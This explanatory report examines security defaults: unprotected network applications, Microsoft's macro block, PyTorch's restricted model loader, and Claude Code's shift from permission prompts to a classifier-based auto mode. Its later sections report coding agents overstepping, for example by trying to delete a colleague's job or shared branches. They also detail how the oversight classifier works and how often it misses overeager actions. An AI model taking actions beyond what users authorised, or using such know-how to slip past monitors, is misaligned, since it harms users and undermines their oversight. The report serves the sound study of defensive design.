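MongoDB is a single product, so its history can't show how much the default matters compared with other factors, such as its users' habits. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 open-source applications that people control through a web browser or over a network. The sample was the five most popular applications in each of five categories, including website systems, tools for running groups of servers, and notebooks for writing and running code.

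The researchers looked for cases where a stranger could take control without logging in. Nine of the applications allowed this by default, four had done so in older versions, and five were safe by default but easy to misconfigure. The remaining seven were outside the study's scope, mostly because they had no such weakness.

On 3 June 2021 the researchers scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses, almost all of the older but still dominant IPv4 range. They found about 2.5 million servers running one of the 18 applications, and 4,221 of these were unprotected. Their results add up to the following totals for each type of default.

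| Default | Applications | Servers found | Unprotected | Share unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe until the user adds protection | Docker, GoCD, Hadoop, Nomad, Polynote, Zeppelin | 4,675 | 2,068 | 44% |
| Unsafe only until installation is complete | Drupal, Grav, WordPress | 1,530,656 | 607 | 0.04% |
| Unsafe in older versions, now safe | Adminer, Jenkins, Joomla, Jupyter Notebook | 68,884 | 412 | 0.6% |
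| Safe | Ajenti, Consul, JupyterLab, Kubernetes, phpMyAdmin | 903,311 | 1,134 | 0.13% |

The website systems are a special case because their unsafe default rarely lasts long. Whoever first opens the setup page of a new WordPress site chooses the administrator's password, so a stranger who gets there before the owner can take over the site. Once someone finishes the installation, the site requires a password.

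Excluding those systems, applications with an unsafe default had a much larger share of unprotected servers than those with a safe one, and the difference does not depend on one or two products. The share ranged from zero for Ajenti to 3.9% for JupyterLab among applications with a safe default, and from 6.1% for GoCD to all eight servers for Polynote among those with an unsafe default.

The scan could only find servers reachable from the internet, so it missed careful owners who kept Hadoop or Docker behind a firewall, and the 44% is not the share of all users who keep an unsafe default. The applications also have different users, and a team that runs Kubernetes may know more about security than one that runs Zeppelin. Both problems make the comparison less exact, but it is hard to see how they could explain a difference this large.

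A safe default also doesn't prevent every accident. Applications with a safe default accounted for 1,134 of the 4,221 unprotected servers, more than a quarter. They have so many users that even a small share switching off the protection leaves many servers exposed.

Karl and colleagues put one unprotected copy of each of the 18 applications online as a decoy for four weeks to see whether attackers would notice. They counted 2,195 attacks, all on seven of the applications. Hadoop, which processes large amounts of data across many computers, received 1,921 of them, the first within an hour. In the sample of compromised machines they examined, the attackers mostly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. One visitor repeatedly tried to shut down the JupyterLab decoy, apparently to protect its owner.

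Nobody attacked the Nomad decoy, although the scan had found more unprotected servers for Nomad than for any other application. Five attackers were responsible for about two-thirds of all the attacks, so the harm from an unsafe default depended heavily on which programs a few people looked for. Four weeks without an attack on a single decoy is not evidence that an application is safe, since an attacker could start looking for Nomad at any time.

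### After Jupyter added a password

Many people who analyse data or train AI models use Jupyter Notebook, which lets them write and run code in a web browser. Anyone who can open a notebook can usually run commands on the computer it runs on. In December 2016, Jupyter Notebook began to require a password by default. By the time of the 2021 scan, 3.3% of the Jupyter Notebook servers on the internet were unprotected, compared with 7.9% for Zeppelin, a similar product that had never changed its default.

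Very old versions made up fewer than 5% of the Jupyter servers but 80% of the unprotected ones. Karl and colleagues found that most of the unprotected notebooks ran releases from shortly after the default changed. Those releases already ask for a password by default, so someone must have turned the requirement off. The paper also mentions hundreds of notebooks still on the old default, which is hard to reconcile with that finding because there were only 313 unprotected notebooks in total.

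The researchers found that people had turned the password off because, after the update, many users could no longer open notebooks they had relied on for years. They asked for help online, and one question on the programming site Stack Overflow had more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer explained how to remove the password completely and included a warning that this was "very unsafe". This is the study's best direct evidence that people undo a safer default when it blocks their work, and it makes the similar explanation for MongoDB more believable.

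Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 unprotected servers every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still online and unprotected at the end. About 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall. Only 139 servers, or 3.2%, had gained protection while staying online, and some of those probably gained it because an attacker had finished installing a website system and taken it over. Owners had updated the software on only 101 servers. A vendor that releases a safer version therefore can't expect most existing servers to be running it a month later.

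Owners may not have known that anything was wrong. When the researchers ran two leading commercial security scanners on the 18 decoys, one flagged five and the other flagged three. Some vendors advertise the missing password as a convenience, and a scanner that looks for bugs can easily miss a program that is working as designed.

### Microsoft blocks macros

Microsoft Office users were at risk from the files they opened. A macro is a small program inside a document, such as one that reformats a monthly sales report. For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files with macros that installed malicious software.

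Office already kept macros off by default, but it showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button. A criminal only had to write an email that persuaded someone to click the button. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how the block works. Windows adds a hidden tag, called the Mark of the Web, to downloads and email attachments. When Office finds the tag on a file with macros, it blocks the macros and shows a warning without the button. To run the macros anyway, a user must close the file, open its properties and tick the "Unblock" box.

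Microsoft's change therefore kept macros from the internet off, as they had been before, but made the setting harder to override. It also moved the override so that users no longer saw it just as a criminal was urging them by email to click.

Microsoft withdrew the block in early July 2022 after some people complained. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) quotes the company as saying it was responding to feedback. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports that security experts criticised the withdrawal and that Microsoft quickly reversed it. Microsoft resumed the block in the main version of Office on 27 July. Some business versions received it in October 2022 and others in January 2023.

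Even then, the change applied only to Office on Windows. Macros still ran in files where the user had already clicked "Enable Content". Organisations that had set their own policy on macros kept it, whether it was stricter or looser than the new default.

### What the fall in macro attacks shows

The figure people usually quote for the block's effect comes from Proofpoint, an email security company. Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file is a single file that holds others, such as a ZIP archive or a disk image.

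The 66% fall came before the main version of Office had the lasting block on ordinary macros. From April, only people who had signed up for a preview version had the block. Much of the fall therefore can't have come from the block stopping attacks. Attackers may have changed their methods as soon as they heard the announcement, since a criminal group that needs reliable tools has no reason to wait until the old ones fail.

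Part of the fall did coincide with a block, however. Proofpoint's figure also covers an older type, Excel 4.0 macros, which Microsoft had separately turned off. According to MSPoweruser, that change reached the main version of Office in October 2021 and some business versions later. Microsoft confirmed in January 2022 that the restriction was now the default, in *Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros now restricted by default for customer protection* (Pidgeon, 2022).

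The start and end dates also matter, because a few large groups can move the totals. Use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because of the group behind the Emotet malware, and then fell again. One company's count of campaigns, based on its own customers' email, will always be somewhat uneven.

The percentages also do not show whether there were fewer attacks overall. Suppose Proofpoint had seen 100 macro campaigns and 40 campaigns with container files or shortcuts at the start. A fall of 66% and a rise of 175% would leave 34 and 110, so the total would have risen from 140 to 144. With only 20 container or shortcut campaigns at the start, the total would have fallen from 120 to 89.

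The security company Sophos saw a similar but not identical shift in its detections from April to September 2022. Wixey (2022), in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?*, found that common types of Office file were declining and disk images were rising, but the usual archive formats such as ZIP had barely changed for most of the period. Wixey thought it too early to say whether archives were replacing macros.

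The longer-term decline is more convincing. IBM (2024) reported that emails carrying documents with malicious macros fell by 93% from 2022 to 2023 and almost vanished after March 2023. By then the block had reached all the main versions of Office. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* also attributes a wider change in criminals' methods largely to Microsoft's decision.

### Where the attackers went

Disk images appealed to attackers because Windows put the Mark of the Web tag on the disk image but not on the document inside it. When someone opened that document, Office treated it as a local file and offered the old "Enable Content" button. Some archive programs also failed to tag the files they extracted. The makers of 7-Zip, a popular free one, added an option in 2022 to copy the tag to extracted files, but Wixey points out that they left it off by default.

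Attackers did not rely on disk images for long. IBM found that by 2023 the most common type of disk image made up only 3% of the malicious container files and archives it saw, probably because few people have a good reason to email one, which makes them easy to filter out. In early 2023 several groups switched to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. They stopped after about three months, and IBM thinks this was probably because Microsoft blocked dangerous attachments inside OneNote files in April.

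Attackers then turned to web links and PDF files containing links. Companies can't block these outright because their own staff and customers regularly send them. In 2023, attackers also exploited a flaw in old copies of Office that Microsoft had fixed in November 2017. Only people who had not installed an update in years were still vulnerable, but there were enough of them that attackers exploited this flaw more than any other in the emails IBM tracked.

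This displacement reduces the benefit of a safer default but does not cancel it. The replacement methods often involve more steps. In one case Wixey describes, the victim had to follow a link, download a disk image and open a shortcut, which then ran a script that loaded the malicious program. Each step gives the victim a chance to become suspicious and security software a chance to intervene. None of these reports measured how many people's computers were infected, so the effect of the macro block on actual harm is unknown.

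### Model files that run code

AI developers face a problem similar to the one with macros. A trained model consists mainly of very long lists of numbers, called weights, and developers download files of weights that strangers have put online. Many of these files use pickle, the programming language Python's format for saving almost any kind of object.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever someone saved. One kind of instruction makes Python call a function named in the file. Normally the function does something harmless, such as recreating a table of numbers in the right shape. But an attacker can name a function that runs a command on the computer, and that command might copy the developer's passwords to another machine. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the developer has used the model, and doesn't show a warning or ask for confirmation.

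PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building and training AI models, loads such files with a function called torch.load. Until version 2.6, released in January 2025, the function followed a file's instructions without restriction by default. Since then it has by default used a restricted loader, which accepts weights and other simple data but blocks calls to functions outside a short approved list. Developers could already choose the restricted loader before version 2.6 by setting an option called weights_only to "true".

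The change broke code that had worked for years. Some developers save a whole model as a Python object, or store training settings and other custom objects with the weights. The restricted loader rejects these files with an error. The developer can approve the specific object types the file needs, or set weights_only to "false" to restore the old behaviour.

Limits seen with databases and macros apply here too. Old installations keep old settings, and AI projects often fix the exact version of every library so that others can reproduce their results. A project fixed to PyTorch 2.5 will keep the unsafe default until someone updates it. A program that already sets weights_only to "false" will still do so in the newest version of PyTorch, much as an old settings file could keep a new copy of MongoDB open.

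Users also reverse defaults that block their work. A developer whose program stops loading a model has the same problem as the Jupyter users who were locked out of their notebooks. Setting weights_only to False takes a few seconds and lets the program load any file, including a malicious one. Approving only the types that a file needs takes longer, because the developer has to identify them, but the loader still blocks all other types.

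Finally, attackers can put malicious code in files that the restricted loader does not check. Many models come with ordinary program files that prepare the data or define how the model works. A developer who runs a setup script that came with a downloaded model gives a stranger the same access to the computer that an unrestricted pickle file would have given.

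## Asking before each action: how developers answer permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required the developer's approval before running most commands or changing a file. Unlike the safer MongoDB and Office defaults, this one works only if developers keep reading the prompts.

### One task and its prompts

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing date test. Claude Code opens the test and searches the project for the code being tested without showing a prompt, because reading and searching do not need approval. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 lists two kinds of action that do need it, changing files and running commands in the shell (the program that passes typed commands to the operating system).

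The agent then tries to run the tests, and the first prompt appears. An example in Anthropic's later documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can answer "yes", "no" or "yes, and don't ask again". The last answer saves an allow rule that also covers later sessions on the same project. A plain "no" stops the agent until the developer types something new.

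The tests show that the code mishandles leap years, so the agent proposes an edit, which brings up a second prompt. It then installs a package the tests need (third prompt), reruns the tests (fourth) and records the change in the project's history (fifth). If the developer had saved an allow rule at the first prompt, the fourth would not have appeared. The developer can also approve all file edits, but only for the current session.

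All five actions are harmless, and a longer job can easily produce a hundred like them. A command that uploaded the project's passwords would appear in the same box, with nearly the same choice of answers.

### The case for asking

Developers have information that filters and sandboxes lack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared group of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to a colleague. Another user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Both commands were ordinary and resembled what the users had asked for. Only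 the users knew which job or branches they meant, and they could have spotted the mistake quickly.

A prompt also gives the developer a chance to stop an action that can't be undone. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of what was affected.

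Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode had replaced the ask-first default. It still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### What Claude Code's users did

The same announcement has the fullest figures on how people used the prompts. Users approved 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in its earlier post on auto mode. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

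Many users had also set the tool to show fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code.

An interpreter rule removes far more protection than it seems to. A developer who is tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that starts with "python". But Python can also delete folders and upload files, and the agent can put a whole program in the command itself. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares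 of those with a rule, about half did, which is roughly a quarter of active users.

Some developers turned the prompts off altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is less useful because it combines developers who turned off every check with those who only stopped the prompts for a command like `npm test`.

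A developer can therefore stay in the default mode and still lose most of its protection. Three-quarters of interactive sessions started in a mode other than bypass, but we can infer little from that about how many of those developers would have seen a prompt before a risky command.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing the default, so it had a reason to pick ones that made prompts look weak. Its competitor Cursor was also announcing a replacement when Gomes and McPeak wrote on its blog that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

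### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone can't show it, because most requests deserve approval. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that the developer doesn't want, perhaps because they would take too long. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random, but the second developer will usually let all ten dangerous commands through.

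Dangerous requests may be rarer still. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer.

Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. But a developer who read plans and prompts with equal care would still reject more plans, because a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a test command can. It may be based on a misunderstanding of the problem, leave out a requirement or include more work than anyone wanted, and the best time to object is before the agent starts.

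The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer foolish commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way. Allow rules mostly remove routine requests, so the remaining prompts should be more questionable, yet the approval rate did not fall. This is some evidence that users became less careful.

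Researchers can directly measure attention to permission prompts only if they know which requests people should have refused. Anthropic ran a test that met this condition with 1,053 paid testers, which the next section covers. Most of the independent evidence comes from asking developers what they do.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, about four-fifths of whom used Claude Code. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed agents' code and how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review.

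Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Checking code and checking actions seem to be separate habits. This is a problem because a deleted folder or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code, which is all that code review covers.

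The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes developers who often approve just one of the seven kinds of action without a close look. For individual kinds, the share among all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable. Approving access to sensitive files that way is harder to defend.

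Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did. But people who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

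These findings all rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. They did not ask about allow rules, and they ran the survey in August and September 2026, while many Claude Code users were moving to a default with far fewer prompts. Some respondents may therefore have been describing a tool that rarely prompted them.

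### What developers say about fatigue

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

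The developers also said that their attention depended on the request. About 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If their accounts are accurate, approving `npm test` without checking it closely may be a sensible way to save attention for requests that need it.

The interviews suggest that developers don't always consider permission prompts carefully. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third, who sometimes bypassed permissions from the start, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

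Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference. A tool that learned from these clicks could grant a standing permission because a developer was tired one afternoon and kept approving prompts.

The participants came from the researchers' contacts, their contacts' networks and online communities. Nobody watched them work, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read requests carefully is probably below 47.7%.

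### What a prompt leaves out

A developer who reads every prompt may still not learn enough to decide whether to approve the action. A prompt shows the command, but the developer needs to know what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, and in 105 of them the user's review of actions contributed to the problem. The prompt gave too little information in 31 of these, and the user had let actions run automatically in 80. A few reports had both problems.

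One example is a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step. Approving it runs whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. "npm test" also looks harmless, but it runs whatever the project's files define as its tests, and the agent may have just edited those files.

A refusal can be just as uninformative to the agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. For example, refusing one command that reads a password file does not stop the agent from trying another.

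Zhong and colleagues gathered their reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from problems that users posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. They labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and checked its work. The reports show how prompts fail but not how often, because people post about harm such as a wiped drive but rarely about a prompt that stopped a bad command. The reports also can't show how many of the 80 users with automatic approval would have refused the harmful action if they had seen it.

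### Letting users write the rules in advance

People who tire of answering prompts could instead decide once, at a calm moment, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in software.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them ("overreach"). The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: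 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model decides what to refer | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," so they still had to decide on most actions when prompted. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in their group.

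It is unclear why people in the rules group approved so readily. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", and people who distrusted a category most may have marked it "never". However, this can't explain the whole gap. Of the 35 people in the group, 31 saw a prompt for the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had seen the prompt and refused, approval would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action.

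Fatigue can't be the whole problem, since the rules group saw fewer prompts and approved more of the overreach. Even the people who saw every action approved 40% of the overreach, after at most 18 prompts. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. For example, 88% of that group agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which no task required but many travellers would welcome.

Nobody's money or data was at risk, and the participants were not developers. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people directly into the rules group. In the original random sample, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people there had written rules. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that writing rules itself made people more lenient.

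The result still gives some reason to doubt that users will protect themselves if a tool lets them set their own limits. Yan's participants mostly left the decision for later, while many Claude Code users gave it up by writing very broad allow rules.

### Is oversight decaying or moving?

Anthropic's usage data suggest a more favourable interpretation of these approvals. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people stop checking each action and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong.

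That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. A developer who approves each action can redirect the agent at a prompt, so someone who has turned the prompts off will need to interrupt more often to exercise the same control. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the ask-first default pushes newcomers towards approving each step. Experienced users may also have differed from newcomers from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the data less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

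The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons listed was to stop a dangerous action. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of their respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Similarly, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

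Developers still seem to supervise whether the agent is doing the right job. Watching it work is a good way to do this, because a misunderstanding usually takes several steps to cause much trouble and the developer can correct it along the way. But watching is poor protection against a single command that deletes a folder or sends a password to a stranger, since the command can finish before anyone has read it. The evidence suggests that developers supervise such commands less closely than they used to. Interviewees describe paying less attention as prompts pile up, and many users have written rules that let almost any command run.

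Developers who prefer to watch the work could use another safeguard against single harmful commands, such as a sandbox. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, people who gave their agents more freedom were no more likely to use extra safeguards, and they approved more actions without close review.

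## Automatic review as the default: Claude Code's change in August 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode in response to users approving actions without paying attention. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, does most of the reviewing. The company first aimed it at people who would otherwise have turned off every check, and five months later it was the default for people who had never chosen a permission mode.

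### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a "research preview" in the week of 23 March 2026 (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). It was available first on the Team plan, and Anthropic promised it within days to companies on the Enterprise plan and customers who connect their own software to Claude through the API (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Developers had to turn it on, and Anthropic still advised them to use it in isolated environments. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's weekly notes, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services in early June, where it was again opt-in (Anthropic, 2026).

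On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise, API and cloud customers so that their administrators could review the change, and Anthropic planned to move them to the new default within about a month.

The change took a little longer than that. Anthropic's change log shows that it stopped charging these customers for the classifier's work by default on 19 September. Anthropic made auto mode the default for people who use Claude Code through other companies' services on 25 September, and for every plan and provider on 28 September. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside reference, describes the same default as of 12 November.

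Enterprise and API customers who open Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code without having chosen a mode now start in auto mode. Manual, Anthropic's name for the ask-first mode, is still the default for organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, and for runs that a script launches with no person present. In those scripted runs, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. Installations older than version 2.1.283 also keep the old default on these plans, much as old copies of MongoDB did.

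On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before the default changes for their organisations. People who use Claude for work other than coding will rely on auto mode's automatic check, but Anthropic has published data on it only from Claude Code, its coding agent.

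### Settings that people had already chosen

Anthropic changed the default mode only for people who had not set one, and those people saw a notice the first time a session started in auto mode. The change did not override a different default that a developer had saved or a default that a company's administrator had set. Some developers with a different saved default saw a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode, and declining left their setting unchanged.

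It is easier to enter auto mode than to leave it permanently. One keypress moves a session from auto mode to Manual, but the next session starts in auto mode again unless the developer changes a settings file. In Manual, according to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a shell command now includes an answer that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode.

Claude Code is stricter about settings that come with someone else's project. If the project's settings file turns on bypass mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and starts in Manual, so a developer who downloads the project doesn't end up in a session without checks. People who copied a MongoDB container image had no such protection from the settings that came with it.

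The new default replaced a human check with an automatic one for people who had never chosen a mode. Auto mode would add a check for people in bypass mode, where about a quarter of interactive sessions started, but the new default did not move them automatically. A developer who starts each session with the bypass command still gets bypass mode, because that command overrides any default. Anthropic announced the change before the switch, so it could not report how many of these developers, who had the most to gain, moved to auto mode.

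### What happens to an action

Suppose the developer from the previous section asks for the same fix to the failing date test. Claude Code reads and searches the project without a check, as before. It now edits the code without a check too, because the file is inside the project and the developer can review the edit in version history. The other four actions are shell commands, which go to the classifier. All four are routine, so the developer would normally see none of the original five prompts.

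Claude Code applies the developer's own rules before it runs the classifier. In auto mode, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, still lets its command through. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let almost anything run, such as one that allows every Python command, and restores them when the developer leaves the mode. These broad rules are a serious weakness of the ask-first mode.

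The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has attempted. It does not receive Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that Claude has read. This prevents Claude from arguing for its own requests and keeps instructions hidden in those contents from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic also found that adding this material made the classifier worse at catching "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. However, without it the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up a job number or made it up.

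A separate check scans incoming files and web pages for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before Claude reads the material.

The classifier checks each action against a list of forbidden types, such as mass deletion of stored data or sending secrets to an outside address, and checks whether the user authorised it. A vague request doesn't count as permission. Anthropic lists both mistaken deletions from the previous section, of the colleague's job and the shared branches, among the actions auto mode should block. The classifier can detect that the user never named the job Claude tried to delete, even though it can't determine which job the user meant.

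When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the developer to approve actions instead. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action in the prompt. If the check returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

Claude Code handles the most destructive deletions separately. When it recognises a command that would delete something like the user's whole home folder, it asks the developer in the terminal whether to run it. If the developer doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command, and an unattended session can continue without the deletion.

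### What the March error rates measure

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it published error rates for the two-step classifier. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. The table shows the error rates for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
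|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps, as released | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that the classifier wrongly blocked, which is an inconvenience. It comes from actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's own employees. The more dangerous error is to let an overeager action through. The classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in a collection of real cases that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

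With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. They aren't, because the collection leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the collection to tune the fast filter, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

The second step reduced wrongful blocks by about 95%, but it let through roughly nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four. Anthropic could have left out the second step, but developers would probably turn off a review that stopped their agent at every twelfth harmless command. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

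Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will still be mistakes. If ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them at the March rates, along with about 40 harmless ones. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of protection. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. But with 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked, sessions of 26 actions each would produce the same 10% even if every action were harmless.

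These rates describe the March version. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default and added many rules, and the August announcement did not repeat these measurements.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode directly with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

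Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would block the same commands. The testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

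The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, while the testers caught 6 that auto mode missed, a difference too large to be due to chance. If an average tester had also had to approve everything that auto mode allowed, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

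Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in a coding agent. The drop may partly reflect differences between testers, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

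The 13.6% figure is unlikely to hold for developers in general. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and the study paid them to complete a coding task. In Yan's experiment, where people's main job was to supervise a simulated assistant, those who reviewed every action stopped 60% of the ones that went too far. The tasks and actions differed, but the gap suggests that people's vigilance depends heavily on what they think their job is.

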